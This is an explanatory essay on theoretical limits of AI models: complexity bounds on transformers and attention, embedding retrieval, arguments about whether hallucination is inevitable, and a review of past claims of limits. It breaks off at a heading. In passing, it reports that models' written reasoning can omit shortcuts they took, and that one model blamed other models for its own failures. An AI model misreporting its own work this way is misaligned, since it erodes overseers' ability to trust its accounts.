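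Tracking five shuffled cups is one of the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it for sequences of every length without writing intermediate steps. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody had proved it by August 2026. In their survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta say it is still open whether TC0 equals P, the much larger class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have settled that question, because P contains NC1. The survey also reports no proof that TC0 equals NC1. Such a proof would remove this bound on state tracking.

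#### Extra depth and written steps

The bound also depends on the number of layers staying fixed while the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a little more depth is enough. A transformer can combine neighbouring changes in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which reduces eight shuffles to one in three rounds. To track n changes this way, a transformer needs at most

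4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 changes and 77 layers for 262,144. A limit that holds for unlimited inputs may therefore have little effect on a deep model at practical lengths.

Training results agreed well with this theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on rearrangements of five objects and measured the longest sequence on which each reached 95% accuracy. According to the line they fitted to the best runs, each doubling of that length took about 4.8 extra layers, which puts the limit at about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network added only about seven rearrangements. During training, the networks received the correct state after every rearrangement, which may help explain why they avoided the difficulty transformers have with parity.

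Chain of thought is another way around the bound. A transformer stays within TC0 if the number of steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but if that number can grow in proportion to the length, the transformer can write the new state after each change, as with running parity. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a slightly idealised transformer with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

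In 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that a transformer with L layers that answers immediately must fail to apply L functions in sequence if its input is long enough. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the proof guarantees this failure only for inputs of at least about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

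Kurtulush also found that writing out steps raised this model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 23.1% to 91.1%. The theorem cannot explain that gain, since the prompts were at most a few thousand tokens long. The gain is consistent with the broader idea that sequential steps are hard to fit into a single pass through the network, but it is better evidence of what these models have learned than of what their architecture can represent.

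#### Olmo Hybrid: a design guided by theory

The theory has also influenced the design of a language model. Recurrent layers can track state but have trouble recalling details from long texts, because their memory has a fixed size. Attention is good at recalling such details but has trouble tracking state. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Olmo Hybrid* by replacing attention with recurrence in three out of every four layers of Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion weights.

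Theory also guided the design of the recurrent layers. At each token, such a layer multiplies part of its memory by a number. In the original version, this number lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying can shrink the memory but not change its sign. Merrill and colleagues used a version that allows numbers between −1 and 1. This layer can track the parity of a string by multiplying by almost −1 for every 1 and by almost 1 for every 0. For 1011, a memory that starts positive becomes negative, negative, positive and negative, which matches the running parity 1, 1, 0, 1.

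Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. When both models used the same method to extend their context, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9% on a test with 64,000-token inputs, compared with 70.9% for Olmo 3. A different method raised Olmo Hybrid's score to 85.0%. It was worse than Olmo 3 at writing code after the main stage of pretraining, but slightly better after the next stage.

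These results are good evidence for mixing the two kinds of layer, although the two models were trained slightly differently. They are weaker evidence that better state tracking caused the gains, because most of the tests do not target state tracking and other developers, including those of Qwen 3.5, use similar hybrids without the sign-changing version. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the link is not obvious and offer a separate theory of why greater expressivity should make training more efficient.

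### The cost of attention

Some proofs concern how long a computation takes rather than whether a network can do it. Standard attention compares each position in the input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. A million tokens require about a trillion comparisons for each attention head, the unit that carries out attention within a layer. Theorists have proved that no algorithm can get the same result in much less time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true.

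#### The refuted hypotheses

SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and every clause must be true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that even with three terms per clause, the time must grow exponentially, as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. SETH adds that this fraction must approach 1 as clauses get longer, so no algorithm can do much better than trying every combination.

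In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms, for any fixed clause length, as 2 raised to a power proportional to

n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

The factor after n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. But the factor shrinks very slowly: ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰. The discovery therefore overturns the hypotheses without making large satisfiability problems easy. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990.

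#### Why the bound on attention survives

The proof for attention uses an intermediate problem called orthogonal vectors. Given two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s, the task is to determine whether some vector in the first list has a dot product of zero with some vector in the second. Under the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, no algorithm can always do this in time n²⁻ᵋ, for any fixed ε above zero, once the length of the vectors grows faster than log n.

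An example from Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, shows how satisfiability leads to this problem. Take the formula

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

and split its variables into the x's and the y's. Each choice for one half becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the choice already makes the clause true and 1 if it does not. Setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true gives (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ to true and y₂ to false gives (0, 1, 1). The dot product is zero, so the two choices together satisfy every clause. If both y's are false, their vector is (1, 1, 0) and the dot product is 1, because the first clause fails.

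With N variables, each list has about 2^(N/2) vectors, so an algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in time n^1.9 would solve satisfiability in roughly 2^(0.95N), which SETH ruled out. But a fast algorithm for satisfiability does not provide one for orthogonal vectors, so refuting SETH removed a reason to believe the orthogonal vectors hypothesis without disproving it.

Some of the original support also remains. The new algorithms work for clauses of a fixed length, and Brunner and colleagues note that the corresponding hypothesis for clauses of any length is still open. Splitting the variables also works for formulas with clauses of any length, but it can produce longer vectors than the standard orthogonal vectors hypothesis requires.

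The remaining step connects orthogonal vectors to attention. If the queries are the first list of vectors and the keys are the second list with signs reversed, the highest score is 0 exactly when an orthogonal pair exists. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows how attention can find the highest score. Its output can give an average of the scores, weighted towards the largest. With n keys, multiplying the scores by β before exponentiating them brings this average to within (ln n) ÷ β of the maximum. For a million keys and β = 50, the gap is at most 0.28. Because the scores are whole numbers, rounding then gives the exact maximum, so a much faster algorithm for attention would also solve orthogonal vectors faster.

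#### What the bound covers

This bound applies when the dimension, the number of entries in each query and key, grows with the length of the input, even very slowly. Huang and Chen give a faster algorithm for any fixed dimension d, with running time close to

n^(2 − 2 ÷ (⌊d/2⌋ + 1))

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In two or three dimensions this is almost proportional to n. Many language models use 128 dimensions per attention head, which gives an exponent of about 1.97. For a million tokens, that would save at most about 35% of the comparisons, and the formula leaves out factors that grow with the dimension and would probably cancel the saving.

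The bound also applies only to methods that accurately compute standard attention on every possible input. A developer can avoid it by approximating attention, skipping most of the comparisons, or using recurrent layers (as Olmo Hybrid does), but the network then computes something different. Quadratic computation is therefore probably unavoidable for exact attention in high dimensions, but not for language models.

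### Searching with a single vector

Many search systems turn each document and each query into a vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose vectors have the highest dot product with the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller and colleagues point out that for any fixed number of dimensions, embeddings cannot reproduce some patterns of relevant documents. With one dimension, every document and query is a single number. A positive query ranks the documents from largest to smallest and a negative query reverses the order, so only two rankings are possible. Among 46 documents there are 1,035 pairs a user might want, but such a system can return only two of those pairs as its top two results.

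Vectors with more dimensions can represent more combinations of documents, but Weller and colleagues found that adding enough documents still exceeded this capacity, even when they fitted the vectors directly to the test. Leading embedding models also did badly on a set of very simple questions about who likes what.

Numerical precision also matters. If each query has only two relevant documents, four dimensions are enough to rank both above the rest in exact arithmetic, however many documents there are. For example, if document number t has the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴), the query (24, −22, 8, −1) scores documents 1 and 3 at 9, document 2 at 8 and document 4 at 0. A similar query exists for every other pair. But the last entry for document 1,000 is a trillion, and a computer that keeps seven digits would lose a one-point difference at that scale.

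The practical limit therefore comes from dimension, precision and training together. When a system fails on a small collection of documents, the more likely cause is that suitable vectors exist but are hard to learn. The limit applies to any system that searches with one fixed-size vector per document at finite precision. A system can avoid it by storing several vectors per document, or by having a model read the query and the document together.

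### A proof that no amount of data is enough

In July 2026, news reports described a proof that AI can never solve some problems. The University of Cambridge announced that even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve certain problems, "no matter how much data it's given". Antipov's *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?", 2026) reported that in extreme cases accuracy can never be better than random choice.

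The proof comes from Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko's *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024), published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It concerns systems whose state x changes to F(x) at each step, where the rule F is unknown. A learner sees pairs of states one step apart and has to work out the system's spectrum, the set of rhythms and rates of growth or decay in its behaviour. In Arctic sea ice data, for example, the spectrum includes a yearly cycle and a slow decline.

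Colbrook and colleagues prove that for some broad classes of system, no single procedure is certain to approach the right spectrum for every member as it gets more data. One such class consists of continuous, reversible motions of a disc that preserve area. For this class, a procedure that makes random choices has, in the worst case, at most a 50% chance of ever settling on the right spectrum. Antipov's report wrongly suggests that this figure is the procedure's accuracy on typical problems.

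It is difficult to know when the data are sufficient. A learner has to estimate averages from samples while also increasing the number of quantities it measures. If it adds quantities too quickly, it relies on averages that have not settled. No fixed schedule for adding them works for every system, because averages can settle arbitrarily slowly. For any given schedule, the proof constructs a system on which that schedule fails.

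More information about the system can remove the obstacle. Colbrook and colleagues provide a procedure that always converges and reports a bound on its error, provided the system is known to preserve volume and there is a known limit on how far apart F can send two nearby states. Even without that smoothness limit, learning is possible in principle if the number of samples goes to infinity first and the number of measured quantities afterwards. The impossibility result therefore rules out a guarantee based on data alone for a whole class of systems and one particular quantity, but it doesn't show that any individual system is impossible to learn.

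The proof covers every algorithm, so the limit is also not specific to deep learning. Like the theory behind Olmo Hybrid, the proof helped its authors design a better method. Their method forecast the edge of the Arctic ice two to six months ahead more accurately than IceNet, a deep learning system. It trained on a laptop in under a second, while IceNet takes more than a day on a graphics processor.

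The paper proves nothing about language models. Colbrook and colleagues suggest that the kind of chaotic behaviour they study may help explain why chatbots drift into false statements, and Antipov's report correctly calls this an analogy. The claim that hallucination is inevitable rests on other proofs, which have their own assumptions about what information a model has and when it must answer.

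## A complete worked judgement: false statements presented as fact

Language models can hallucinate, or present a falsehood as fact, even when the prompt lets them decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Many people have concluded that language models will always hallucinate, and several published proofs seem to support that conclusion.

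### Defining and measuring hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for more than one kind of failure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with a document or instruction the user supplied. Most of the evidence below concerns factuality errors in short answers.

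The firm Artificial Analysis measures these with a test of factual recall. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm calculates

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In late 2026 it varied widely between leading models.

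| Model | Hallucination rate | Month of report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The reasoning setting apparently matters too, because its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium effort.

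These rates do not show how often a model states a falsehood, because they leave out the questions it gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, a hallucination rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that knows little can have a far lower rate if it declines most questions. The lowest rate in an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

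Models' factual knowledge has improved quickly. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A year later, the leading model was right more than six times as often as it was wrong, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. But the wide range of hallucination rates suggests that learning more facts does not by itself stop a model from answering when it does not know the answer.

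Some apparent hallucinations are grading errors. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) checked 60 replies on which a language-model grader and a text-matching program disagreed. The language-model grader agreed with the final labels on 87% of these replies, and the program agreed on 10%. A fair test also needs a prompt that lets the model decline to answer. Some wrong answers are common human misconceptions that the model repeats, rather than guesses.

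### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that covers every language model, whatever its architecture or training data. The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

1. List every model at every stage of its training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on. A program can produce such a list for a class that includes all current models.
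2. List every possible prompt in the same way.
3. Make a table of each model's answer to each prompt.
4. Define the correct answer to prompt 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to prompt 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on.

Every model is now wrong about at least one prompt. A stronger rule makes the correct answer to each prompt differ from the answers of all models numbered up to and including that prompt's number. In the invented example below, the answers are numbers. The first rule adds one to the bold answer, and the stronger rule adds one to the largest answer from model 0 down to the bold one.

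| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 4 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **3** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 3 | **9** |
| Correct answer, first rule | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct answer, stronger rule | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Model 0 is wrong about prompt 0 but right about prompt 1 under the first rule. The stronger rule makes model 0 wrong about every prompt, model 1 wrong from prompt 1 onwards, model 2 wrong from prompt 2 onwards, and so on, so every model makes infinitely many errors.

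The weak point is that this "truth" exists only to contradict the models. Nothing in the proof shows that birthdays or court cases follow such a rule. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, who also call hallucination inevitable, add an argument about a real question: whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many errors on such questions, a programmer could add a table of corrections and obtain exactly the program that Turing ruled out. The model must therefore make infinitely many errors. (Their own version of the diagonal argument for infinitely many errors fails. It picks the model to contradict with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it guarantees only one error per model.)

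#### Rare errors and the option to decline

A model can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely. Suppose users send prompt 0 half the time, prompt 1 a quarter of the time, prompt 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every prompt from number 30 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one in only about one request in a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that suitable training can make the probability of error as small as desired, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. The data required may be far more than anyone could collect, so the theorem is not a practical remedy, but it does show that the computability argument cannot explain the error rates that people observe.

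The impossibility proofs also depend on the model having to answer. Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the one correct output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" usually counts as one. The proof about whether programs stop allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies systems that may decline to answer. Computability limits how many questions such a system can answer without error, but it does not force the system to say anything false, because the system can always decline. In a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program that always replies can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one. A system that never errs must therefore decline some questions that mathematicians could settle. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition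 alone.

### The argument from facts seen once

A second proof, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), addresses frequency directly. It applies to base models, which have had only pretraining, and concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from a rule. It assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the model is calibrated, meaning that statements to which it gives a certain probability occur about that often in real text.

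Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a billion times, and 20% of those mentions are the only one for that person. If one-off mentions are that common, many other people's birthdays are probably missing from the text. A standard statistical estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that about 20% of birthday mentions in new text would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text.

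A calibrated model reproduces this pattern, so about 20% of the birthdays it states belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. Nearly all of those dates are wrong, because only one of 365 possible dates is correct for each person. The facts seen once serve only to estimate how much is missing, and the model may get those facts right.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

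error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ w − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, with s at 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, so the rule "20% seen once, 20% wrong" holds only for very large datasets.

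The proof applies to any model fitted closely to the distribution of its training text, including models that aren't transformers or don't predict one token at a time. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if a model gave its likelier statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss.

The argument leaves many errors unexplained, since it gives no reason for a model to be wrong about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training text. Models do rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in that text repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that this may happen because models have limited capacity to store titles. The framework also defines truth oddly. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it counts as a fact anything that the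 source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate by stating a truth that Wikipedia lacks.

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

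### Why scoring rewards guessing

Developers can train a model to abstain, but the usual tests give them little reason to. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine used right-or-wrong marking with no credit for "I don't know".

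A developer who chooses between models by accuracy can pick the one that makes far more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

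Their remedy begins with an old idea, a penalty for wrong answers. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t, gives one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, and subtracts t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is c, a guess earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), so a guess with 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average.

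| Threshold t | Penalty | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The newer part of the proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

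### What abstaining costs

Abstaining also loses some correct answers. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the published scores with no penalty and with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct: one answer | Correct: abstaining on disagreement | Wrong: one answer | Wrong: abstaining on disagreement |
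|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The models avoided about two to four wrong answers for each correct answer they lost, but an ordinary accuracy table would show all four models getting worse. The method also uses more computing power, since it needs two answers and a comparison.

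Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Commercial pressure may favour guessing even if benchmarks change. Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred confident false answers to an admission of ignorance.

### Do models follow the stated penalty?

When the prompts stated the scoring rule, the four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four averaged below zero when they answered normally, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

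Moon raises a more serious objection after testing 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention further, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. A rise in abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the threshold rule, because these models were responding to the option to reply "I abstain" and not to the threshold.

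In another of Moon's tests, the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. The threshold still made little difference. Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot be the whole explanation for these models, although larger ones may do better. The four frontier models did at least change their behaviour in the right direction.

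Models do carry information about their own reliability. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measured how well the probability a model gave to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 73% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a model may still answer when its confidence is too low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, when its instructions set no confidence threshold, tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%.

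Software outside the model could apply the threshold instead. Moon tried this with a corrected measure of confidence, and it clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon tuned the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, it did worse than that line at a threshold of 0.75. Such a filter probably needs tuning for each kind of question.

Abstention also doesn't prevent falsehoods that a model rates as highly probable, such as popular misconceptions. Better data or access to a search engine may correct some of these. But search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

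### The written verdict

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an intrinsic property of language models, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that it is not inevitable, because models can abstain. Much of the disagreement arises because the two papers hold different things fixed, so the verdict below includes them.

| Part of the verdict | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | A model answers a short factual question with a falsehood, presented as fact, when it could have declined. |
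| Present standing | A limitation of leading models in late 2026. Its size varies greatly, from 4% to 59% of the questions that four of them did not answer correctly. |
| Fundamental to | Programs that must answer every question, including ones no program can always settle. Also calibrated base models trained on finite text, for facts that follow no pattern. |
| Probably incidental to | The transformer and next-token pretraining, if developers can change post-training, scoring and tools. |
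| Evidence | Proofs support the two fundamental claims. The incidental claim rests on low rates in some current models, the gains from abstaining on disagreement, and signs that models carry usable information about their own errors. |
| Scope | Short questions answered from memory. The verdict does not cover long reports, summaries of supplied documents or an agent's account of its own work. |
| Main doubt | Nobody has shown a model that answers a broad range of questions and never states a falsehood. Some models also ignore the stated cost of an error. |
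| What would overturn it | A proof that ordinary questions must produce frequent errors even when a model may abstain and search would overturn the incidental claim. Repeated failures by several developers to make errors rare without losing most correct answers would weaken it. A calibrated base model with far fewer errors than the share of facts seen once would show that the theorem's assumptions do not describe real training. |

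## How past judgements of permanence have fared

Researchers have been making claims about the limits of neural networks since the 1960s, and enough time has passed to check the older ones. Some were right about the systems of their day but wrong about later systems. Predictions of success have often failed too.

### *Perceptrons* and its reception

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, was an early neural network with a single layer of trainable weights. It added up weighted inputs and produced a positive output if the total passed a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can and cannot compute.

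The smallest hard case is parity with two bits, in which the answer is yes if exactly one input is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, the four possible inputs require

0 ≤ t,  w₁ > t,  w₂ > t,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights work.

The theorems in the book are more general. Rosenblatt's machines had fixed detectors between the image and the trainable weights. Minsky and Papert proved two results about such machines, both of which still hold. A machine of this kind can compute the parity of an image only if at least one detector looks at every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs some detectors that cover more and more points as the image grows.

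A second trainable layer solves the two-bit case. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output is yes when only the first unit is on. Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorems about machines with many layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem. Researchers rejected it in the 1980s by training multilayer networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributes to the error. Parity on long strings remains hard for transformers to learn.

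In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the sociologist Olazaran disputed the usual story that the book proved neural networks were a dead end and researchers abandoned them. He argued that this "official" reading arose because symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules, became an established field with its own funding and authority. Researchers' own interpretations of the debate varied considerably. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, a US Navy research official, as saying that the defence research agency ARPA gave symbolic AI much more money than the Navy gave Rosenblatt. The book probably strengthened a shift that also had other causes, so its effect on research is poor evidence of how much it proved. According to Triple Ampersand (2020), the official version is still common in writing about AI.

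### Ten limits from 2018

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) listed ten limits of the approach. Nine of the headings include the words "thus far", so the list describes the systems of the time without calling their limits permanent. Marcus made a stronger claim in the abstract, that deep learning must be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence.

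Marcus did not define what would count as overcoming each limit, so the criteria below are based on the examples in his paper and the challenges he proposed, such as learning one game in a way that helps with another.

| Marcus's label | It is overcome if | Evidence by late 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "data hungry" | A system learns new concepts from a definition or a few examples, after about as much training data as a person gets | Models can learn a new rule from ten examples in a prompt, but Llama 3 trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a child hears | Reduced |
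| "shallow and has limited capacity for transfer" | Skill survives changes to a task without retraining | GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, but variants of elementary questions still cause errors | Reduced |
| "no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure" | A system builds new, deeply nested structures correctly | Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Overcome |
| "struggled with open-ended inference" | A system draws conclusions from scattered or unstated information as well as people do, in any subject | The same proof, but no model met Epoch AI's staff standard in November | Reduced |
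| "not sufficiently transparent" | Engineers can trace a leading model's decision to causes they understand | Researchers have done this for a two-layer network that multiplies; models' written reasoning can leave out shortcuts they took | Standing |
| "not been well integrated with prior knowledge" | A system applies knowledge that people have already written down to new problems | New mathematical results that draw on a wide range of known techniques | Overcome |
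| "cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation" | A system learns what causes what by acting, and allows for the effects of its own test setup | Success in games without instructions, but GPT-6 Astra blamed other models for failures that its own output limit had caused | Reduced |
| "presumes a largely stable world" | Accuracy holds up as conditions change | Search supplies recent facts, but weights stay frozen and rare driving scenes remain a risk | Reduced |
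| "answers often cannot be fully trusted" | Errors are rare, even when someone tries to cause them | Some leading models guess on half the questions they cannot answer correctly, and adapted attacks beat most published defences | Standing |
| "difficult to engineer with" | Engineers can guarantee how a network will behave in new conditions | Networks with equal test scores can behave differently elsewhere | Standing |

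The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Formal proofs nest expressions within statements and statements within larger arguments, so the result is strong evidence that deep learning systems can handle hierarchical structure. It also counts against a 2012 claim, which Marcus quoted again in 2018, that deep learning techniques "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences".

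The proof is weaker evidence about open-ended inference, because Alpöge guided the approach, the goal was exact, and Lean could reject faulty steps. Lean cannot account for the reasoning, since a checker does not decide what to try next, but few questions in business or politics have a checker.

Two of the marks each depend on how strictly one word in the heading is read. If "natural" means built into the architecture, the limit on hierarchical structure still stands, because a transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens. The limit on causation also stands if "inherently" is read the same way. Both headings then describe how the systems are designed, so no improvement in what the systems can do would count against either heading.

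The three remaining limits all concern predicting a network's behaviour. Developers have made much less progress on this than on improving networks' capabilities.

#### Marcus's own assessments

Marcus has not rescored the 2018 list, but in 2024 he graded his 2022 essay describing deep learning as hitting a wall. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he marked most of its statements "still true" and called the essay "right on the money", though he would have softened the title slightly. Some of the statements were almost certain to remain true, such as the remark that AI attracts a lot of hype. Others depend on phrases like "genuinely understand", which have no agreed test.

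In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" but advised scepticism. Most of the post is commentary by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who pointed out that mathematicians had to find the counterexample in a long transcript and rewrite it as a proof. He also argued that such models do best in a few suitable areas, mainly mathematics and programming. Later evidence supports the second point more than the first. The Riemann proof came in a form that a computer could check, but the same generation of models still fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks. Newport also quoted the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who credited the model's success partly to "familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery". This is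 good evidence that the sixth limit, on prior knowledge, no longer holds.

Marcus's central claim is harder to score. In a later essay in Nautilus, he stood by a 2012 statement that the most powerful systems use deep learning as one element among many. In the 2024 assessment, he counted adding search to a language model as a symbolic technique. By that standard, Claude working with Lean is a hybrid system, and its proof supports the claim. Someone who asks only whether a neural network can do the reasoning would count the same proof as evidence against it. Further benchmark results would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about which feature of the system should decide the question.

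### Underclaiming

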